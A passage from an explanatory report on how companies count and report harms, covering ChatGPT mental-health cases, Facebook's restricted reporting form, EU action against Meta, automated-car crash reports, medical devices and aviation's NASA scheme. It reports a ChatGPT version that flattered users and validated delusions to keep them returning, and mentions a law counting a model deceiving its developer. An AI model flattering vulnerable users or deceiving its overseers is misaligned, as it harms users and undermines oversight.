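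OpenAI also had no quick way to count such users. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, and the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. In the same month, OpenAI researchers and a team at MIT published a study based on survey answers from more than 4,000 users and a month-long trial with 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

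According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested encouraging users to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed, and the idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged that some users had been severely affected. Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT began in May, about two months after the emails reached Altman. By then OpenAI had received the warning but had not yet acted on it, though a reminder to take a break might not have stopped Brooks.

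The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Like the counts in press-based incident databases, this number is a lower bound, because it depends on which families talked to journalists.

### Too few people to read the worst conversations

Companies can also fail to read disturbing chats in time when nobody has complained. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. The title implies that some users were already beyond help by the time someone read their messages.

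A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose 1,000 alarming conversations arrive each day and the team can read 900. After 90 days, 9,000 are waiting, and a new one waits ten days unless somebody moves it up the queue. Sorting by urgency gets the most obvious emergencies read sooner, but a slowly growing delusion like Brooks's would probably stay near the bottom of the queue.

OpenAI has described "a small team" that reviews conversations when its systems detect a user planning to harm others. The reviewers can ban accounts and may refer an imminent threat to the police. Automatic detection triggers these reviews, so they are little evidence of how the company treats user reports. They do suggest that OpenAI, at least at that stage, reserved human review mainly for danger to other people, which would not have included harm by the chatbot to its own user.

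*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people also read users' ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. The company could evidently arrange for people to read chats when it wanted to. Without staff numbers for both kinds of work, it is hard to say whether safety review got less than its share of staff.

Slow reading is the best explanation for this case, and it doesn't require anyone to have wanted a low number.

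### Usage targets in release decisions

The reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They describe goals for usage at the company but no goal for the number of harm reports, so the failures there are not evidence of what happens when a company scores its teams on reports.

The usage goals still mattered. In early 2023, Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, had OpenAI start measuring how often people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. That month, OpenAI tested several versions of the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, each on a different group of users. Users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and did too much to keep them talking, but OpenAI released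 it anyway.

This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's home builder, who works less carefully when the customer pays for speed. OpenAI had a number for the return rate, but the objection was a judgement by people who had read the answers. At that point OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have turned the objection into a number as well, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI says it looks at the return rate because users who come back show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but people in a delusion also come back.

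By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, after users mocked it online. The emails in March had not prompted such a quick response. Public ridicule may work better than private messages, and it reaches the company through a channel it doesn't run. HH was also much easier to fix, because engineers could restore the previous version, whereas nobody yet understood what the emails meant. But Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, including the March update that OpenAI had just restored.

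Later complaints pushed OpenAI in the other direction. In August it released GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more. Outside psychiatrists who compared it with the previous model found it better at recognising mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. By October Altman was promising a friendlier chatbot, and Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

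A user who writes that an update took away a friend is reporting harm, if harm includes emotional harm. If OpenAI had scored the GPT-5 team on such reports, a safety improvement could have counted against the team. The users whom the old model had harmed most may have wanted it back, and those who were deluded had probably never complained about it.

### OpenAI's estimates from conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of each of three kinds of distress. The estimates come from an analysis of users' conversations, so they don't depend on anyone complaining. The last column applies the percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

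| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them would overstate the total. The suicide figure for messages also includes vaguer hints than the one for users. The Brooks complaint includes suicidal thinking in the 0.07%, but OpenAI estimates it separately.

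OpenAI warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve. When a condition is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, software that catches 90% of them flags 630. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, that adds about 1,000 people, so most flagged users show no such signs. Halving the false alarms would cut the number of flagged users by about 31%, from roughly 1,630 to 1,130, even though just as many people showed signs. OpenAI can correct for this by having people check some of the flagged conversations. But a company that used the raw number as a score could improve it by changing a setting in the software.

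Mental health professionals who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people will never have a crisis, so that range doesn't contradict the 0.07% figure.

Signs of illness in users don't show that ChatGPT harmed them. OpenAI's figures on the chatbot's answers are a closer measure of harm. The company estimates that after an update, ChatGPT's answers in these kinds of conversation fell short of OpenAI's standards 65% to 80% less often. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers in difficult conversations with the older GPT-4o's, and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones. The two ranges have different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't suggest that OpenAI exaggerated. But OpenAI wrote the standards and organised both measurements, and the clinicians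 agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what counted as a good answer.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of user reports alongside these estimates. If it had, outsiders could have roughly compared the two over time. If reports fell much faster than bad answers, that would suggest that people were finding it harder to complain, or had given up.

### How Facebook made reporting harder

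Facebook removes hate speech, which it finds through software and user reports. In 2019 it deliberately made reporting harder, according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) summarises the newspaper's findings. Users had to get past extra hurdles to file a report, and Facebook changed an algorithm so that it ignored more of the reports they did file. The company also cut the time human reviewers spent on hate speech complaints, according to an excerpt of the Journal's article in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

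At the time, Facebook was publishing a figure that improved when users reported less. The proactive rate is the share of removed posts that the company's software found before any user reported them:

**proactive rate = removed posts found first by software ÷ all removed posts**

In *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019), Facebook reported that the rate for hate speech was 65%, up from 24% a little over a year earlier, and said the rate "typically reflects how effective AI is". A made-up example starting from 65% shows why the rate may not reflect AI's effectiveness.

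| What changes | Found first by software | Found first by users | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 650 | 350 | 65% |
| Software finds twice as many posts | 1,300 | 350 | 79% |
| Users report half as many posts | 650 | 175 | 79% |

The rate is the same in the second and third rows, although Facebook removes 650 more hateful posts than before in the second and 175 fewer in the third. Delay alone can also raise the rate. If a user gives up on a complicated form and the software finds the post a day later, the post counts in the software's column instead of the users', even though more people have seen it in the meantime.

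The Journal concluded that the changes inflated the apparent success of Facebook's AI in public statistics. That is very likely true, but the software had also clearly improved, and the changes can't explain most of the rise in the reported rate. By the third quarter of 2020, Facebook (2020) was reporting a rate of about 95%. If the software had found no more posts than before, the number that users found first would have had to fall by 90% to produce that rise. Facebook also said that it proactively removed 15 times as much hate speech in 2020 as in 2017.

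Saving money is the motive with the most evidence. Facebook spent $104 million on human moderators in 2019, three-quarters of it on responding to user reports. An internal document set a goal of cutting the cost of reviewing hate speech by 15%. If that goal applied to the same budget and all of the savings came from user reports, Facebook would have had to spend a fifth less on them. Ars Technica treats the higher proactive rate as a side effect of the cost-cutting.

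This is still a case of a company restricting a reporting channel because the number of reports counted against someone. The score was a budget, and each report added to the cost, which created the same incentive as deducting a point from a safety team for every report. The published extracts don't establish that the people who redesigned the form were the ones who had to meet the goal. A chatbot company could create the same pressure without setting a target for harm reports, by telling its support desk to spend less per user.

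Companies can have good reasons to add a step to a reporting form. Many users report posts they merely dislike, and a question or two can filter those out and leave reviewers more time for serious cases. But one person who helped write an internal report said in writing that Facebook "may have moved the needle too far". Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said that Facebook had since removed some of the barriers, though not all.

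### Facebook's reply

Facebook rejected the charge that it had misled the public. The vice-president responsible for this work argued in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) that critics were misusing the proactive rate, which had by then passed 97%. He conceded that the rate "doesn’t tell us what we are missing" and preferred prevalence, the share of views on Facebook that are of hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 5 views in 10,000.

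Rosen is right that prevalence is the better measure. It has a great advantage for keeping reports honest, because companies can't lower it by making the report form longer. A longer form would raise prevalence if hateful posts stayed up longer as a result. But two years earlier Facebook had presented the proactive rate as a guide to how well its AI worked, so readers had reason to take it that way.

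The internal documents look much worse than the prevalence figure. In March 2021, Facebook employees estimated that its automated systems removed posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. Both figures can be correct, because hate speech can be a tiny part of what people see even if the software removes little of it. Facebook also points out that it shows suspect posts to fewer people without deleting them, which lowers prevalence but doesn't count as a removal.

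A worldwide average can hide places where both software and reporting work badly. Facebook estimated that it identified just 0.23% of the hate speech posted in Afghanistan, where it had no dictionary of slurs for the local languages. Afghan users could have reported posts the software missed, so making the reporting form harder to use probably did the most damage where the company had the least other information. A chatbot that recognises distress well in English but poorly in Pashto would have the same weakness.

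### The European case against Meta's reporting tools

In April 2024, the European Commission opened a case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its reporting tools. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, a European Union law, against the largest platforms. The act requires online platforms to give users an easy way to report illegal content. The platform must then remove or block the content, or tell the user why it won't, as heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* explains. Users must also be able to appeal.

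In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking these rules (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and extra demands on people making reports. It also found "dark patterns", designs that steer users away from what they are trying to do. The Commission thought these could confuse and dissuade people who wanted to report child abuse material or terrorist content, so Meta's system for flagging and removing it might not work, according to the press account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta said it disagreed with any suggestion that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok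 in breach of transparency rules*.

These findings support the claim that Meta's channel was too narrow, but they don't explain why it was. Someone at Meta may have wanted fewer reports to save money, as in 2019. Or Meta's lawyers may have wanted enough detail to judge whether a post was illegal, which is harder than judging whether it is rude. The Commission didn't need to settle this, because the law requires an accessible channel whatever the company's motive. Such a rule is therefore easier to enforce than a ban on suppressing reports, which would require proof of intent, like the documents in Walter Cardin's desk.

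At the end of November 2026, the European Commission accepted Meta's commitments to simplify reporting and appeals, without issuing a final ruling on the point (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users should be able to report illegal content in two clicks (Euronews, *Meta muss illegale Inhalte auf Facebook und Instagram in zwei Klicks*, 2026). Meta has four months to make the changes (Holt, *Meta avoids a hefty EU fine*, 2026). If it meets that deadline, European users will have the simpler tools almost three years after the case began.

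A few days later, the European Commission also accused Meta of failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said Meta had not given people adequate tools to report these advertisements, even when they recognised a scam. This finding is also provisional and Meta can still contest it, but it could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission wants users to be able to report large numbers of suspected scams easily, so the promise of two-click reporting for illegal content evidently did not satisfy it.

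The simpler tools will probably make Meta's figures look worse at first. Suppose a fifth of users give up at each step of a form. With five steps, 33% of those who start will finish, and with two steps, 64% will. Reports would nearly double even if the number of illegal posts stayed the same. Meta made its promises for users in the European Union, so if it keeps the old forms elsewhere, researchers could compare how reports change in the two groups. They would also need to know how many of the additional reports were correct, because an easier form attracts careless complaints as well as good ones.

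## What AI operators report to regulators and investors

Meta's two-click form will help people send reports to the company. In some fields, a company must also report harm to a regulator or warn its investors about it. These disclosures can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or a lower share price. US rules on automated cars are among the most detailed.

### Crashes of automated cars

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers both systems that do all the driving, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while a human stays alert. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline is five days if the crash killed someone,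 sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist being hit. Operators of driverless cars must also report many minor crashes monthly.

The five days start when the company has "notice", which includes any customer complaint, lawsuit or news story, whether or not the company has verified it. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because its support staff doubt the customer. But it doesn't have to report a crash it never hears about. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for owners to write in, so its count will look worse.

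NHTSA publishes most of each crash report and uses the reports to decide which crashes to investigate. An investigation can end in a recall. No set number of crashes brings a penalty, but failing to report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA's crash reporting rules changed in June 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that companies previously had to report some crashes within one day. If several companies are responsible for the same car, only one now has to report, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of some very minor crashes, such as when another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage.

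That seems reasonable, since such a crash reveals little about the robotaxi's software. But the change lowers the count without making any car safer, so anyone comparing 2024 with 2026 first needs to remove the older crashes that the new rules would exclude. The count may also include duplicates, because NHTSA can't always tell when two reports describe the same crash. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, objected that the changes do little about companies that under-report.

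### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, on time, but did not mention the dragging. It omitted the dragging again in a follow-up report on 11 October and first described it on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. A simple count of crashes would have been correct throughout, but both earlier reports left out the detail that revealed a fault in the software.

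NHTSA could have found the dragging anyway, because Cruise sent it the full video on the day of the first report. Cruise employees had also tried to show the video in a call that morning, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. These actions seem inconsistent with a plan to hide the dragging. Cruise nevertheless accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede or influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

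Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. It also paid California's utilities regulator (CPUC) $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). It had first offered $75,000, and CPUC asked why it should not pay more. These sums are small for a car company. *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024) mentions that Cruise also lost its California licence and recalled 950 cars, which probably hurt it much more. However, the crash itself contributed to those losses, so they don't show how much Cruise lost by withholding information.

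Under the settlement, Cruise rechecked its older reports and added details to four, all of them on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It also had to tell NHTSA how many miles its cars drove in each zip code. The general reporting rules don't require companies to report mileage, so no one can tell from crash reports alone whether one company's cars crash more often per mile than another's.

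### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had reported some crashes several months or more after they happened. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla blamed a data collection problem and said it had fixed it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent the following month, lists about 120 of these late reports. Many have consecutive numbers, which suggests that Tesla filed them in batches, as a company would after discovering a backlog. The numbers don't show how the backlog arose or why nobody noticed it sooner.

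A late report eventually enters the count, but the same letter raises the more serious possibility that customers had told Tesla about crashes it never reported. NHTSA asked for a list of every such crash since August 2021. NHTSA has to rely on Tesla to search its own complaint and warranty files, whereas the inspectors who checked nursing homes could use hospital bills.

Another NHTSA investigation shows how much customers can add to what a company reports. By December 2025, NHTSA had documented 80 traffic violations by Tesla's driver-assistance software. It learned of 62 from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and 4 from the media, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla has to report crashes but not every red light its cars run, so these figures don't mean that it concealed the rest.

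In January 2026 Tesla complained that answering several inquiries at once, including the one into late reports, was "unduly burdensome" and made its answers worse. It still had 8,313 records to check by hand in the traffic case, which would take four weeks at about 300 a day. Tesla presumably has the money to hire more people. At the maximum daily fine, a report six months late could cost it about $5 million, though the Cruise settlement suggests that NHTSA may accept far less.

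### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate crash rates from its crash reports. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads.

Waymo's crash rate and the human crash rate come from different sources, which miss different shares of crashes. Waymo must report to NHTSA any crash with an alleged injury, and its cars' sensors record most contacts. The human rate comes from police records, and many people never call the police after a crash. Waymo therefore raises the human rate, using NHTSA's estimate that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. For every 68 injury crashes the police record, Waymo counts 100.

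This adjustment is fair, but Waymo chose it and benefits from it. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. The 32% under-reporting figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the rate may differ between cities, but no plausible local figure would remove the advantage.

Hidden crashes are also an unlikely explanation. Waymo would have to be reporting fewer than one in five of its injury crashes to be no safer than the adjusted human average. Injured people, their lawyers and the police would surely have noticed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study that compared insurance claims instead of crash reports and also found substantial reductions. Claims are a useful check because the other driver decides whether to make one.

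Waymo uses the recorded figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries without adjusting them. It doesn't adjust the airbag figures because it knows of no good estimate of how many such crashes the police miss. If human drivers fail to report some crashes of either kind, these comparisons understate Waymo's advantage.

Minor crashes are much harder to compare. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour, and few human drivers would report such a bump. Waymo's page gives two figures for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported, 60% and 69.7%. A researcher would multiply the police count by 2.5 using the first figure and by 3.3 using the second. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) removed its comparison of all police-reported crashes from the page, explaining that police data in California omit many minor ones. The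 explanation is sound and the results can still be downloaded, but any company that chooses which comparisons to display has an incentive to pick favorable ones.

Crash reports can still be useful without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses reports from every company to compare driverless cars with human drivers by their mix of crash types, such as collisions at junctions. This can show which kinds of crash driverless cars are relatively good at avoiding, but not whether they crash less often than human drivers.

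### Reports about medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States have a broader duty. They must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would likely do so if it happened again, so the count includes some near misses. A large number of reports can lead to a recall, while a manufacturer that fails to report risks a warning letter or legal action.

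Medical device manufacturers often miss the 30-day deadline for reports. In a 2025 BMJ study, Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within 30 days, and 9% took more than six months. Many of the others had missing or invalid dates, so nobody could tell whether they were late. The figures cover all devices, most of which contain no AI.

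Even a punctual report about an AI device may not show what went wrong. In 2024 Handley and colleagues read 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in about a quarter of them, but about a third contained too little information to decide, so the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. The report form was not designed to record the software version or the data the software had received, and a nurse who sees a wrong reading may have no way to find out.

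Problems can also lie in how people use a device. In a 2023 study by Lyell and colleagues, only about 7% of 266 reports about devices with machine learning described such a problem, for example relying on a device for something it wasn't meant to do. Those reports were about four times as likely as the others to involve harm. The share of these reports may be small partly because manufacturers looking for faults in their devices may not regard users' mistakes as reportable.

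### What investors learn

Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They needn't disclose an incident just because it hurt someone. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined how often documented AI incidents appear in company filings. They took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving 21 listed companies, and searched each company's filings for the following year.

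| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The search probably missed little. When Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows, they found no disclosures they had overlooked. But four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for more than three-quarters of the incidents. The sample also leaves out private companies and incidents that the press never covered.

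Most of these incidents probably made little difference to the companies' finances, so the low figure isn't evidence that they broke the law. The incidents that companies did disclose tended to involve large losses or formal legal action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million. General Motors reported one of about $478 million at Cruise, more than 200 times what Cruise paid in the three penalties over its crash reports. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to be disclosed than mild ones, but with only seven disclosures the study could hardly have detected a difference.

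Most of the general language was only loosely related to the incident. It matched both the technology and the kind of harm in 84 of the 278 cases. *Whose Risks Count?* applied a different test to 1,901 incidents, checking whether the company had disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In half the cases, it had not. Filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, which the company itself pays for. They covered the types behind only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media, which fall mostly on other people.

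More disclosure doesn't necessarily give regulators and investors more information. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of these statements were generic. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research that found companies' warnings about cyber risk became a poorer guide to later breaches after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include warnings regardless of their actual exposure. If every company gives a warning, readers can't use it to tell which companies are at greater risk, just as regulators can't pick out suspicious payments when banks report every one.

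Disclosure might still encourage prevention. *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that injuries at US mines fell after mining companies had to include their safety records in financial filings. But mine operators report their own injuries, so some of that fall could be due to operators suppressing reports.

### New laws on AI incidents

Several laws require, or will soon require, AI companies to report incidents regardless of what the product is used for. The incidents these laws cover are far rarer than minor car damage such as a bent bumper.

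| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | What a high count can cost | What silence can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Investigation and orders to fix the system | Penalties under national rules |
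| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident, defined as above | Evaluation of the model and limits on its sale | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents | No set penalty | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation |
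| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million, to the state | Critical safety incidents | No set penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| California's companion-chatbot law | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state's suicide prevention office | An annual deadline | A published figure that may look bad | Lawsuits by injured users, but no specific fine for a missing report |

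Not all of these duties apply yet. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once the rules apply, providers will usually have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died. The EU's duty for general-purpose models already applies, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law starts in January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

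Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion would almost certainly not have triggered a report under SB 53. The law's critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen models or by a loss of control over a model. They also include catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer also counts if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's definition is wider and could include a serious psychiatric breakdown that a chatbot contributed to, but someone at the company would first have to recognise the connection.

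These laws also give companies less reason to look for harm than NHTSA's rules do, because a company that reads few complaints will discover few incidents. Under NHTSA's rules, a carmaker has notice of a crash once a customer alleges one. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the EU's high-risk rules, the provider reports once it has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident.

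The fines are modest. A million dollars is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers, and far less for the largest. If the state detected one in five hidden incidents, hiding one would cost a company $200,000 in fines on average. Companies have less to fear from reporting under SB 53 because it exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. However, this also prevents the public from comparing companies.

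California's companion-chatbot law comes closer to scoring operators on a count. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and the state will publish the data. A high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the operator is good at detecting distress, and an operator could lower the number by making its software less sensitive to it. Lawsuits are a weak way to enforce this duty because few users could prove that a missing annual report injured them.

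Outside auditors could check whether companies' records are complete. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. They agreed under the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to check against. The accord doesn't require companies to report user harm or fine them for refusing an audit, though a company that backed out would risk embarrassment. Whether the audits improve harm reporting will depend on auditors' access to complaint logs and on how freely staff may talk to them.

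### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI and three of its former employees disagree about how freely staff could talk to an outside evaluator. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information.

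The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still reveal something the company had good reason to keep confidential. A company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose findings it dislikes. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the messages and the policies. The dispute, as reported, didn't concern harm reports from users, and no evidence links it to a count that operators are scored on.

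The dismissals could still affect what other employees are willing to say. In a letter, the three dismissed employees said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about them had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did can't be sure how to avoid being dismissed too. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act, but its list of recipients doesn't include evaluators such as METR. A written agreement between the company and the evaluator on what staff may share would make the boundary clearer, provided that somebody outside the company also had a say in whether an employee had crossed it.

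## Reporting systems that keep the count informative

Aviation has had written rules for half a century on what staff may tell an outside body and what can happen to them afterwards. The rules resulted from a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

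### Sending reports to someone who can't punish

The Federal Aviation Administration wanted to hear about near misses like that one, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. So it asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Anyone can submit a report, though about 70% of those received in February 2026 came from pilots.

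The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections for people who report. Each report carries a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to ask follow-up questions, then stamps it, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still open a case, but the pilot escapes the fine or suspension if they filed a report within ten days, broke the rule by accident and had no other violation on record from the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

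A pilot who reports their own violation therefore faces a lighter penalty than one who is caught, as Kaplow and Shavell recommend on theoretical grounds. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, and they call the NASA system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator. They add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents that reflect badly on its own work, and that an agency like NASA has less reason to worry about such reports.

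By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts to people who could fix a hazard, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA also credits the reports with contributing to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments, but says nobody can know how many accidents they prevented. In 2025, when it asked the government for permission to keep collecting reports, NASA said that removing the protections would cause "a significant loss of safety data". NASA was arguing for its own programme, but the claim is plausible because pilots often file to escape a sanction, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

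The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, though this doesn't matter much while nobody is scored on the number. NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports in 2025, with airlines forwarding 85% of them from their own systems, so one more airline joining the scheme could raise the total even if flying became no more dangerous. When reports passed 100,000 in 2023, NASA read the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but a reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, advises caution about any statistical claim based only on the number of reports.

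American hospitals have a similar arrangement that has worked less well. A 2005 law lets them send confidential reports of harm to patient safety organizations, outside bodies that analyse the reports and have no power to punish. In 2025 HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* concluded that these bodies had helped some hospitals improve but that the programme had fallen short nationally. Definitions of harm varied so widely that the reports were difficult to combine. Some hospitals withheld data because they weren't sure the legal protections would hold. Hospitals and the outside bodies had rarely involved patients and families. By March 2026 the agency that oversees the programme had carried out two of the report's four recommendations, on involving patients and on clarifying data protections, but not the one on aligning the programme with other safety work.

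Separating learning from punishment is therefore not enough. A pilot reports to one recipient, can read the conditions on a single page, and gets a stamped receipt. A hospital has to decide as an institution whether to share its data, and its lawyers have to predict how a court would rule. These differences probably explain part of the gap, but it is hard to tell which mattered from one programme in each industry.

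For AI, a university or an agency without enforcement powers could take confidential reports from support agents and engineers at every operator. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but perhaps a dozen people know why a particular chatbot fails, so deleting the name from a report won't hide who wrote it. The recipient could wait for several reports about the same fault before issuing a warning, though this would delay the warning. Operators would also have to agree in writing that filing a report doesn't breach confidentiality.

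An operator could promise not to close a user's account over anything a harm report reveals, except a deliberate crime. This waiver would help only users who broke the operator's rules during the conversation they want to report.

### Letting outsiders look for patterns

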